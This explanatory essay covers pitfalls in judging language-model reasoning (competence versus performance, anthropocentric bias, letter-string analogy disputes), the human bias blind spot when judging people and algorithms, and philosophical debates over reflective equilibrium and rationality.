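Even if we know that an agent is rational, we may need to know what it believes before we can tell what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house that only one possible hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet, so the better hand wins the money. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to hold the winning hand. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he does hold it. She is rational in both cases, though her goals are opposite.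 We could distinguish them by finding out how she made the decision, or by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but both methods rely on many other assumptions about people.

### When the test causes the failure

An evaluator who blames a wrong answer on the model's reasoning also assumes that nothing about the test caused the error. A student can fail a test on a subject she knows because she is anxious, or pass without knowing the subject by cheating. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses these cases to illustrate the distinction between competence and performance. The paper defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which avoids claiming that a model "knows" things.

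Psychologists apply this distinction to both people's successes and their failures. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers who study models use it almost exclusively to discount successes. They see this as a sign of anthropocentric bias, by which they mean judging models by human standards without adequate reason and refusing to recognize abilities that differ from ours.

One form of this bias is to treat every failure as proof that the model lacks the ability. To test whether a model is sensitive to English grammar, researchers can ask it to reply 1 or 2 to show whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence. They can also directly measure which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The direct measurement often gives better results, because the question requires the model to judge grammar explicitly as well as be sensitive to it.

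A model may also fail because it has done too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that had to complete a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something is too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of internal computation and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds. Similarly, a person may get a sum wrong in her head but right on paper. In other cases one process disrupts another, as when memorized answers interfere with a general method of addition that a small network has learned.

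Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences with one clause inside another. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the right and wrong forms of a verb. After "The keys that the man", for instance, the next verb should be "holds", not "hold". The models made almost no errors on this inner verb.

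Lakretz and colleagues then added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets". With a singular noun between two plural ones, all four models did worse than chance, choosing the wrong verb more often than the right one. People had done better than chance in an earlier experiment with similar sentences in Italian, though they also found the inner verb harder than the outer one.

The people in that comparison had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received only the sentences. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen noticed this difference and gave models a few examples before the test. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Lampinen also found that even trained people seemed to perform near chance the first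 few times they met a difficult structure.

The examples probably showed the models what the task was rather than teaching them the rule, since a few sentences could hardly teach English grammar to a model that lacked it. And if examples do count as teaching, so does the training that people received.

### An unfamiliar alphabet

A dispute over letter-string analogies has been harder to settle. In a simple problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of problem.

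In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West raised the possibility that GPT-3 might only have learned patterns in the ordinary alphabet, and tested it on altered problems. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell tested people and three GPT models with many invented alphabets. One of these swaps b and u, so b follows t. Replacing the last letter of q r s t with the next letter should then give q r s b, but a solver who relies on the ordinary alphabet will answer q r s u.

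On the simplest problems, people gave the expected answer 75% of the time across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the unfamiliar ones, especially those made of symbols. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models often lacked the robustness of human analogy-making.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, answered that the altered problems also require counting, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet. Models at the time counted badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used code to find the positions without being told to, and did about as well as people. Its mistakes were also similar to people's. It had followed a valid alternative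 rule in 46% of them, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

This reply has weaknesses. Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in the altered alphabets. Webb and colleagues also told GPT-4 to give only its answer when it had no access to code, but with code it usually wrote out its reasoning first, so the written steps may explain part of the improvement. Even so, the same model solved the problems under better conditions, so its earlier failures didn't show that it was incapable of analogy.

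A single mark for a whole answer can hide which part of it is wrong. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examined the letters one by one in a simple version of the task. After two examples, both models it tested largely solved problems in which the last letter moves forward. When the first letter had to move back, one model got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

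Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a method lacks generality if it differs from the human one "mechanistic chauvinism." Someone making this assumption might refuse to count GPT-4's success with code, because people don't write code to find a letter's place in a list. In their example, a system that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person adds that way, whereas a system that has only memorized an enormous table of sums can't, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table.

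Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a starting point for judging models, but not as a requirement. The case for using people as the standard is that human thinking is the only undisputed example we have, and that models learn from human writing. But if the definition of reasoning included having a brain, no experiment could help determine whether a model reasons.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this bias to what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial", and counts holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet either as an example of it. People solved only 26% of the hardest letter-string problems, so a model's failure on one of them is weak evidence that it lacks a human ability.

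### Reading human thought into a text

Anthropomorphic bias, the opposite error, is attributing human qualities to a model without enough evidence. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers judge models harshly because they want to avoid this error, and accept that it may be the more irresponsible of the two.

In a passage that Lander University (2005) reproduces, Davidson says that charity requires us to see others as "more or less rational creatures mentally inhabiting a world much like our own." We usually have plenty of evidence for this about a person besides her words, but with a model we may have only the words. Charity can then lead an evaluator to fill the gaps in a model's argument, as she would for a colleague, and so give it credit for steps that she supplied herself.

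A high score can also mislead an evaluator. Lewis and Mitchell gave people and models grids of digits with one entry missing. When the missing entry was in the usual bottom-right corner, GPT-4 scored 81% and people 72%, which looks like superior reasoning. When it could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48% while people scored 77%. GPT-4 could locate the missing entry in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it probably hadn't misread the format.

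In another task, GPT-4 chose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. It chose correctly in 16 of 18 cases when the correct story came first, but in only 11 of 18 when that story came second. In many cases the correct story also matched the third story sentence by sentence, so a solver could have picked it without following what caused what. The models tested date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the same kind of shortcut could raise a current model's score.

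Examining the inside of a model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Millière and Rathkopf recommend it as the most direct way to find out whether something unrelated to the ability being tested caused a failure. They also warn that a feature researchers find in a network may contribute little to what the network does.

### What a matched test requires

People often receive help that models don't. In the letter-string experiments, Lewis and Mitchell had each person try an example and then showed them the solution. They also rejected the submissions of four of their 263 participants for failing attention checks. The models received no worked example, although the researchers tried several prompts, including one similar to the instructions for people, and used the one that worked best.

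The tests given to people and to a model should be equally demanding in everything except the ability being tested. Identical instructions are not enough, because the same requirement can be trivial for a person and difficult for a model. A person can easily look back at an alphabet on a screen, for example, while GPT-4 had trouble keeping track of positions in it. The evaluator should explain the task to both, give them comparable practice, and let the model write out its steps if people may use paper. The evaluator should also check separately that both understand the parts of the task, and vary details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the options.

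An evaluator must also score people and models the same way. Lewis and Mitchell point out that letter-string problems have no single correct answer, and that Webb and his co-authors relied on their own intuitions to decide which answers to count as correct. If an evaluator accepts an unusual but valid rule from a person, she should accept it from a model.

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes comparing models with people on accuracy, response times and patterns of error as problems become more complex. If the same problems are hard for both, this is some evidence that they use similar methods. If not, the model may still reason well in a different way.

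The help must also have a limit. A researcher who keeps adding hints until a model succeeds can explain away any failure, just as the strongest principle of charity can explain away any absurdity. The rule that Thagard and Nisbett propose for people suggests two requirements. Researchers who blame the model should have evidence of what it did instead of reasoning correctly, and those who blame the test should identify the feature that caused the failure and show that the model succeeds without it. Webb and colleagues came close to meeting the second when they identified counting as the obstacle and gave GPT-4 a way to count.

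Some evaluators need to measure a model's performance rather than its competence. A hospital that plans to use a model without worked examples should test it without them, because the model's actual performance will affect patients.

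## Why people see bias in others, and in algorithms, more readily than in themselves

Even a fair test needs someone to mark it, and evaluators have biases of their own. These can be hard for them to correct because people tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. A language model is an "other" in this sense, so an evaluator may spot a bias in its answers that she would miss in her own. Whether she does depends on what causes the blind spot and on whether she regards that way of reasoning as a bias at all.

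### Evidence for the blind spot

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, including the self-serving bias, which is taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions used neutral words such as "tendency". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75.

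Students at a prestigious university may have reason to think they reason better than the average American, so the next survey asked 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. They still rated themselves less biased (5.05 against 5.85), but the gap was smaller and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. Seventy-six travellers at San Francisco's airport also thought themselves less biased than the other travellers that day. In a later survey of more than 600 US residents, more than 85% thought themselves less biased than average. If "average" means the median, many of them were wrong, because at most half of any group can be less biased than its median member.

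Surveys like these can't show which people are wrong, since some really are less biased than average. Pronin and her co-authors got around this by producing a bias in the laboratory. They gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence and made up the scores, so that one student in each pair did well and the other badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score rated the test as more valid than the partner did, by an average of 4.53 to 2.13 out of 7. The experimenters then described the self-serving bias and showed each student both scores and both ratings. Students in these 15 pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30) more than their own (3.57). Every student was somebody's partner, so both averages describe the same 30 people and would have been equal if everyone had judged correctly.

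Warning people about a bias may not be enough to make them admit they have it. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to compare themselves with the average Stanford student on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how they thought objective measures would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said they had rated themselves too favorably. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest. Some of them were surely right, but probably not all 60, because that would make about two-thirds of the students better than average.

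The effect has replicated well. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that a team led by Chandrashekar replicated the original results in preregistered experiments in 2021. The paper's own two experiments, with 1,057 people, found a blind spot for every bias tested. The first used 14 descriptions from a questionnaire in *Bias Blind Spot*, by Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues. The second included the conjunction fallacy and outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out), which both matter for judging reasoning. The gap for the conjunction fallacy was small (4.50 for oneself and 4.75 for others, out of 7). The review *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* adds that the blind spot begins in childhood, appears across cultures and affects people working in medicine and law.

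### Why people miss their own biases

One of the two main causes Pronin (2007) names, besides the wish to think well of oneself, is that people judge themselves by their thoughts and intentions but judge others by their behaviour. A manager who has hired only men may remember thinking about merit and conclude that sex played no part. Her colleagues can't see her thoughts, so they look at whom she hired. Bias mostly works without conscious thought, so she was unlikely to find it by examining her own mind. Psychologists call this misplaced trust in looking inward the introspection illusion.

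If this explanation is right, people should not rate themselves better than others on failings they can easily notice in themselves. Pronin and her co-authors asked the 30 students about procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these (5.68 against 5.05), although the difference could have been due to chance.

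The failings people notice in themselves also tend to be less embarrassing, so the wish to think well of oneself could explain the same pattern. The airport survey was designed to separate the two explanations. Travellers claimed to be less prone than others to biases that are hard to notice in oneself and to biases that reflect badly on a person. They made no such claim about biases that are easy to notice or fairly harmless. But the hard-to-notice biases and the embarrassing ones were largely the same, so the survey couldn't show which quality mattered.

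The other cause Pronin names is what psychologists call naive realism, people's tendency to take their own view to be plain fact. People who believe they see a matter as it is expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree, so they conclude that something is distorting the judgment of anyone who disagrees. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross trace the blind spot partly to this reaction to disagreement. Two teachers who give an essay different marks may each conclude, without being vain, that the other is biased.

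The evidence for the introspection illusion is weaker than its popularity suggests. In 2007, Pronin and Kugler found that people said they relied on introspection to judge themselves and on how people generally behave to judge others. When Mandel and his co-authors repeated the question, participants said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. Reliance on introspection explained only about 1% of the variation in people's blind spots. However, this test may be a poor measure of the illusion, because people have to introspect to report how they reached a judgement.

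Mandel and colleagues favour a simpler explanation for much of the effect. Participants read in the questionnaires that people in general show a certain bias, and then rate the average respondent. A sensible participant repeats what she has read when she rates others, but she can't learn from it whether she has the bias herself. In the first experiment, 74% of participants put others above the middle of the scale and only 50% put themselves there. The explanation would also account for why the Stanford students thought their parents no more biased than themselves, since they knew their parents well and didn't have to rely on a general statement. It fits the small experiment with made-up test scores less well, because each student judged a particular partner whose score and opinion were on the page. The questionnaires may well exaggerate the blind spot without creating it.

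Choosing clever evaluators doesn't solve the problem. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots in both of Mandel's experiments (a correlation of 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). They did show less bias on three of the six tasks in the second experiment, but their larger blind spots don't seem to reflect accurate self-assessment. The size of a person's blind spot for a bias didn't predict how much of that bias she showed, except for the halo effect (letting one good quality influence how other qualities are judged). West and colleagues reported a similar result in 2012. A highly able evaluator may make fewer of some errors, but her confidence that she avoids a particular error is little evidence that she does.

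### People who rejected their own arguments

The blind spot concerns how biased people think they are. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people also find the fault in an argument more easily when it seems to come from someone else. In the study, 237 people worked through five short logic problems, each with an unstated premise. In a problem of this type, they might read that none of an orchestra's violinists are left-handed, and have to decide what follows about its musicians. The right answer is that some of the musicians are not left-handed, but it is tempting to conclude that none of them are left-handed. Participants chose one of five answers and wrote an argument for it.

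The participants then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their earlier answer and with another person's answer and argument, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers told each participant that she had given a different answer from her real one, and presented her real answer and argument as another person's.

About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. Of the 108 in the main analysis who had not, 60 rejected their own argument. The group of 108 rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones, so they were finding real faults as well as being harsher. The share of right answers on that problem rose from 41% to 62%.

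Seeing a problem a second time probably doesn't explain why people judge their own arguments better when they think those arguments are someone else's. In a second experiment, with 174 people, Trouche and his co-authors asked for a quick answer and then for an argument, with a chance to change the answer. Having to justify an answer helped very little, as people changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones. When they later saw their own argument presented as a stranger's, those who missed the switch rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

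Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some participants who missed the switch were not paying much attention. Those who noticed it had tended to do better on the problems, so the results may describe weaker or less careful reasoners. Trouche and colleagues used a cautious test of who had noticed, since most participants who said they had could not identify the altered problem. This makes it more likely that the remaining participants were deceived, but it does not show that they were typical reasoners.

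The switch also led participants to believe both that the argument was someone else's and that they themselves had given a different answer. Trouche and his co-authors think the disagreement matters a great deal, because earlier research found that people check an argument less carefully when they accept its conclusion, whoever wrote it. If so, an evaluator will look hard at a model's argument when she disagrees with the answer and let a bad one pass when she agrees. Her closer scrutiny would also lead her to fault the model wrongly at times, since participants rejected about four in ten of their own sound arguments.

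### The same ratings, attributed to an algorithm

In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) studied how people judge a program that has learned from their own decisions. Carey Morewedge describes the method in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. In nine experiments, participants rated Uber drivers on their skill or trustworthiness, or said how likely they would be to rent various Airbnb listings. They saw relevant details, such as star ratings and the number of trips a driver had made. They also saw a photograph that revealed a driver's age, sex and attractiveness, or a name that suggested a host was white or Black, which should not have affected their judgments.

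Each participant then saw a summary of either her own ratings or the ratings of an algorithm trained on her ratings. The researchers described a bias, such as guests being less likely to rent from hosts with distinctly African American names, and asked her how much it had influenced the ratings in the summary. For race, age, sex and attractiveness alike, participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own.

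Participants who saw more bias in an algorithm's ratings than in their own could have been right, since an algorithm may exaggerate the biases in the data it learns from. So in some experiments, researchers showed participants their own ratings but said an algorithm had produced them. These participants still saw more bias than those who knew the ratings were their own. Relabeling the ratings doesn't change how biased they are, so at least one group misjudged them.

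Some participants may have recognized their bias but been unwilling to admit it. The researchers therefore offered a cash bonus to anyone whose judgement matched that of another participant who had seen the same decisions, but the difference remained. The bonus rewarded agreement rather than accuracy, because no one could check how much a photograph had influenced someone, but it gave participants a reason to describe their ratings as another person would see them.

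Celiktutan and colleagues found that participants saw less bias in their own decisions than in an algorithm trained on those decisions. They saw as much bias in that algorithm as in other participants' decisions, or in algorithms trained on those, so they were not especially hard on machines. The effect also appeared among women and Black participants. People with a stronger bias blind spot were more likely to show it, which supports the idea that the blind spot is behind the result. The wording of the task alone does not easily explain the result, since participants were told about the same bias whichever summary they saw.

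In the final experiment, participants could correct their own ratings, which some of them believed an algorithm had made. Those participants made more corrections, and their final ratings were less biased. So the extra bias they saw was at least partly real, and not just a result of suspicion of algorithms.

### Which causes remain when the reasoner is a machine

An evaluator can't look inside an algorithm for intentions, so she judges it by what it does, as she judges other people. The introspection illusion therefore doesn't arise. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) also propose that people project their own way of deciding onto other humans more than onto algorithms. The evaluator may therefore make the same excuses for a colleague that she would make for herself, but she doesn't make them for an algorithm.

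The algorithms in the rating experiments produced only numbers, but a language model can write that it considered only an applicant's qualifications. The evaluator may accept this as she accepts her own memory of having thought only about merit, and stop checking whom the model recommended. A written explanation could plausibly bring back some of the illusion, though the experiments with drivers and listings didn't test this.

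The wish to think well of oneself also matters less when people judge an algorithm. Morewedge told Advanced Science News, in *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024), that most people want to ignore race, so they feel threatened by the idea that it influenced their ratings. They can admit the same influence in an algorithm without threatening their self-image much, even when the algorithm learned it from them. The threat is greater for a developer who evaluates her own model, or a doctor who persuaded a hospital to buy one.

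People who judge a machine are still subject to naive realism, the tendency to take one's own view as plain fact. An evaluator with this tendency has a reason to look for bias in a model when its conclusion differs from hers, just as she would with a colleague, but a conclusion that matches hers seems factual to her. So although judging a machine removes much of what stops people from admitting a bias, it doesn't give them a better standard for recognizing one.

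### Biases that people do not recognize

The rating experiments made racial bias easy to recognize as a bias. Most people already think that a host's race should not affect a booking, and the researchers named the bias before asking about it. People recognize bias less reliably without this help. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a hiring experiment, about 60% of the participants who received ethnically biased recommendations didn't notice the bias. Participants with a more negative view of the minority group were more likely to miss it, which fits naive realism, since the algorithm's scores agreed with what they already believed.

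Some people may not look for bias in algorithms. *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence* cites several studies in which people considered algorithms more objective and less biased than humans. People can also underestimate a biased algorithm's effect on them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the biased algorithm had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy.

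A habit is harder to correct when the evaluator thinks it is good reasoning. Celiktutan and her co-authors found that participants saw more influence of race in the algorithm's decisions than in their own, but no more influence of relevant features such as user reviews. Suppose an algorithm learns from the evaluator who judges treatments by counting recoveries. It rates a treatment highly because 581 patients got better, although untreated patients recovered at the same rate. She may see that the 581 recoveries led to the high rating, but she considers them a proper reason for it, like a good star rating, so she sees nothing to correct.

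The experiments on arguments are more encouraging, because participants found many of the faults in their own reasoning without being told what they were, once they thought the argument was a stranger's. Most of them presumably understood the logic well enough to see the mistake but had not bothered to check. However, they also had a reason to look for a mistake, because they believed they had given a different answer. An evaluator who shares a model's error doesn't have that reason. Even with it, participants accepted about a third of their own arguments for wrong answers.

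Seeing an argument from outside therefore helps people most when they have the right rule but failed to apply it. It helps much less when their rule is wrong, as with the students in the selection task whom even a counterexample didn't persuade, or the evaluator who counts recoveries and any colleagues who learned the rule with her.

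## How a community can accept a faulty rule without noticing

Suppose the evaluator who counts recoveries checks her rule. She finds that it fits the conclusions she usually draws about medicines, and that she would defend it if asked. Her colleagues say the same. According to an influential theory by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, she has then done all that anyone can do to justify a rule of inference.

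### Justification by agreement

Goodman was answering David Hume, who asked what justifies our expecting bread to nourish us tomorrow. Bread has nourished us in the past, but nothing guarantees that it won't poison us next time. Goodman thought we should first ask how anyone justifies a rule of logic. He answered that we compare rules with particular inferences, changing a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept and rejecting an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change.

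Suppose someone believes that whatever has always happened will go on happening. She has woken up every morning so far, so by this rule she will never die. She can't accept that, so she narrows the rule. When no such conflicts remain, her rules and inferences are in what John Rawls later called reflective equilibrium. Goodman conceded that the procedure looks circular, since rules and inferences justify each other, but he held that this agreement is the only justification either needs. His answer to Hume is that our belief about bread follows from rules that match the way we reason on reflection.

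Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, separates two versions of this idea. Reflective equilibrium might be evidence that a rule is good, or it might be what being justified consists in. Stich attributes the second version to Goodman and argues against it.

### Bad rules that pass the test

In 1980, Stich and Nisbett objected that plainly bad rules would pass Goodman's test for many people. One is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that in a fair game an outcome becomes more likely the longer it fails to appear. The chance of at least one six in eleven rolls of a fair die is 1 − (5/6)¹¹, or about 87%. After ten rolls without a six, the chance of a six on the eleventh is only 1/6, or about 17%, but the gambler feels as if the 87% still applied.

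Reflection doesn't always remove the error. In an 1874 edition of his *Elements of Logic*, Henry Coppée taught that if one face of a die hasn't come up in very many throws, its chances rise until it is almost certain to appear. Stich and Nisbett note that Coppée was professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania when his book first appeared, the same post Goodman held when he published his theory.

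Experience doesn't reliably correct the gambler either. At a fair roulette table, someone who bets on a long-absent number wins as often as someone who bets at random, so her win rate doesn't show her that her rule is wrong. When the number comes up, she takes it as confirmation. The rule also works elsewhere. Stich and Nisbett note that the longer we have waited for a working lift, the more likely it is to arrive in the next few seconds.

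Their second example concerns families in which both parents are in the 95th percentile for height. The children will, on average, be closer to the mean for their generation, because the heights of parents and children are only partly correlated. This is called regression to the mean. If, for example, the children are on average 0.7 times as far from the mean as each parent, they will average 1.15 standard deviations above it, compared with 1.64 for the parents. That puts them at about the 87th percentile. Most people expect the children to be, on average, about as tall for their generation as the parents are for theirs. When psychologists asked people for the principle behind such predictions, the rules they gave left out regression. An evaluator using such a rule would mark down a model that gave the right answer.

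Stich and Nisbett add the habit of counting recoveries as a third example. They admit that some of their evidence is anecdotal, and that psychologists had better evidence that people make these errors than that people would endorse the rules on reflection. Stich later argued that the objection doesn't need the missing evidence, because a single possible case is enough to show that being justified isn't the same as being in reflective equilibrium. It's easy to imagine a thoughtful person who reaches equilibrium with an absurd rule and is still unjustified, and Coppée may well have been one.

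### Three replies on Goodman's behalf

A defender of Goodman could say that these people haven't reflected enough, and that a little instruction would persuade them to drop the bad rule. Stich and Nisbett agree that it often does. They would ask someone who believed the gambler's fallacy whether past throws of a die have any causal effect on future ones. If she said no, they would ask how a long run without a six could then change the chances, and she was usually ready to give up the rule.

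But instruction can also lead people away from a correct rule. Stich and Nisbett told a few people that a fair coin must produce roughly equal numbers of heads and tails in the long run, so extra tails must follow a long run of heads. Some began to doubt their rejection of this gambler's fallacy, and Stich and Nisbett stopped there for moral reasons. The argument is wrong, though it sounds good. The proportion of heads approaches a half without any extra tails, because the early run becomes a smaller share of all the tosses. After ten heads in a row, we should expect another 1,000 tosses to give 500 heads and 500 tails, which makes 510 heads in 1,010 tosses, or 50.5%.

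This was an informal trial with no reported numbers, so it can't show how easily people change their minds in either direction. But it gives some reason to doubt that reflection leads each person to one fixed result. The result may depend on who teaches them, and regression is so counterintuitive that a plausible false rule may be easier to teach than the correct one.

One could also defend the gambler's rule by saying that it is justified for the gambler, though not for us. Stich and Nisbett find this bizarre. In *Is Man a Rational Animal?*, Stich later allows that the position may not be completely untenable, but it would mean that almost any rule could be rational for somebody. An evaluator could then justify any mark by saying that it follows from rules she accepts.

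Stich and Nisbett first propose that a rule is justified if it matches the considered practice of the relevant experts in a society. This rules out the gambler's fallacy, and it fits the way sensible people defer to a mathematician who tells them that a proof is wrong. But if "justified" meant "accepted by experts", anyone who said "the experts reject this rule, but it is justified" would be contradicting herself, and Stich and Nisbett think she may only be foolish. They conclude that someone who calls a rule justified means that it matches the considered practice of whichever people she thinks appropriate. Some disputes about whom to trust would then have no rational solution and would be settled as political disputes are, by power, personal style or accident.

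Stich later rejected the appeal to experts for the simpler reason that experts can go wrong together. We can't avoid this problem by defining experts as people whose reasoning is justified, because justification is what we wanted to explain. For example, a student who consulted Coppée's textbook was consulting an expert. She could have consulted a better one, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had described the same mistake among lottery players sixty years earlier. But she would have needed a way to know whom to believe.

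Some philosophers expand the test to require that a person's rules also agree with her views about meaning, knowledge and the mind. This "wide" reflective equilibrium is harder to refute, partly because nobody can tell whether anyone has reached it. Stich doubts that it would remove bad rules, since many people hold outlandish philosophical views that could support such rules.

### Different communities, different standards

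Stich later goes beyond Goodman, arguing that people may learn some of their ways of reasoning from those around them, as they learn a language. We don't mind that our neighbours taught us English rather than Korean, since one language is about as good as another. But most of us think some ways of reasoning are better than others, so we would be disturbed to find that we reason as we do only because of where we grew up.

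Many philosophers would respond by analysing what "justified" means and then checking whether our reasoning qualifies. Stich objects that we probably learned this concept from our community too. Imagine another society that reasons very differently and has its own word for good reasoning. Each society's reasoning meets its own standard, which doesn't help us decide how to reason. In *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies* (1991), Stich says the argument doesn't depend on whether such societies exist. There are many possible standards, and the only special thing about ours is that we use it. He could learn to judge beliefs by their agreement with a venerated text, for example, but he wouldn't care about the result.

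Stich would rather ask which way of reasoning is most likely to bring about things he values. This gives an evaluator a reason to care whether her standard works, but she still has to predict the consequences of each way of reasoning, and she will do so with the methods her community taught her. If she judges treatments by counting recoveries, she may use the same count to conclude that this method has served her patients well.

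### Cohen's defence of human rationality

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show that ordinary people's basic reasoning ability is irrational. He opens *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (2008 reprint) by observing that the students in whom psychologists find serious errors go on to run the sophisticated institutions of modern civilisation.

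Cohen's main argument, which Stich sets out at length, starts from the claim that a theory of how we ought to reason rests on intuitions about particular cases, put into the simplest system that covers most of them. Cohen adds that a psychological theory of people's competence has to explain the same intuitions, and simplifies them in the same way. He concludes that the two theories must match. On this view, people still make mistakes, but these are errors of performance, caused by such things as inattention or poor memory. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of English grammar can still lose track of a sentence with thirty clauses.

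Stich thinks the comparison with grammar works against Cohen. French and English speakers have different linguistic competences, so Stich sees no reason to assume that everyone has the same competence in reasoning. Cohen briefly suggests that this competence may be innate, but that is a claim for psychologists to test. If competences differ, Cohen's method produces several theories of good reasoning and no way to choose between them. Going with the majority wouldn't help, since most people seem to neglect regression to the mean. Stich finds some hope in the possibility that people learn their competence, because teachers could then improve it.

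Cohen also claimed that anyone can, in principle, learn the correct rules. Stich answers that this is plainly false of people with severe dementia, but a defender could restrict the claim to healthy adults. The main difficulty is defining "competence". If it covers every rule a person would accept after good enough teaching, Cohen may be right that competence is rational. But an evaluator marks a model's answers with the rules she has now, and rules she might learn later don't improve that marking.

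In *Rationality and reflective equilibrium*, Stein (1994) finds that neither Cohen's general argument nor the version based on reflective equilibrium establishes that people are rational. In *Without Good Reason*, Stein concludes that the question is empirical and needs an advanced cognitive science to answer it. Stein ends the book by criticizing confident people on both sides for going beyond the evidence (quoted in *Humans*, Times Higher Education, 1997). J. D. Kenyon, who reviewed the book there, suspected that Stein was too ready to treat systematic errors as signs of innate irrationality. He hoped it would always be possible to explain them more simply, as mistakes that generally rational people make in particular circumstances. Even if he is right, an evaluator could be in such circumstances without knowing it.

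### When research on a bias may share the bias

Psychologists may share the biases they discover in other people, and these biases may affect their research. Some critics concluded that nobody could justifiably believe that humans reason badly, since that belief would itself come from human reasoning. Stein rejected this argument because people who use a faulty principle in some situations may not use it in others, such as the laboratory. In *Self-reflexive cognitive bias*, Mugg and Khalidi (2021) agree with Stein but think that a narrower version of the argument raises a real problem.

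Suppose a study finds evidence that people favour information that supports what they already think. The researchers may then have favoured results that supported their theory, which gives us a reason to trust the study less. But if we reject the study for this reason, we seem to accept its conclusion. Raymond Nickerson, who reviewed the evidence for this bias in 1998, admitted that his own review might be an example of it. Mugg and Khalidi think this possibility should have worried him more.

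One of the two ways out they describe is to show that the bias affects the researchers or the people they study, but not both, because the two groups were in different situations. William Brewer, who had studied how theories influence what scientists observe, later recognized that he and his colleagues had concentrated on harmful influences because they were so eager to show them. His admission gives reason to doubt how harmful the influence usually is, but not whether it exists.

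The other solution is to explain the researchers' mistake without appealing to the bias. David Dunning and Justin Kruger reported that unskilled people tend to overestimate their own performance. In one study of this kind, 95 first-year medical students performed a resuscitation exercise. An examiner failed 36 of them, but only three students thought they had failed. Critics said that statistical errors produced much of the supposed effect. Dunning replied that if he and Kruger were incompetent without knowing it, they were examples of their own theory. The critics needn't accept this, because people can make a statistical mistake, and be too confident about it, for ordinary reasons.

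In two other cases, Mugg and Khalidi see no way for researchers to avoid the bias they describe. One is the "inherence heuristic", a tendency to explain things by their inner nature rather than their history or surroundings. For example, people say we drink orange juice at breakfast because it is refreshing, and overlook a 1920s advertising campaign. Mugg and Khalidi had earlier accused the researchers who proposed the heuristic of explaining people's answers by the inner nature of the human mind, which would be an instance of the same tendency. The other is Gigerenzer's "bias bias", a tendency among researchers to see systematic biases where there are none. In making this charge, Gigerenzer attributes a systematic bias to his colleagues.

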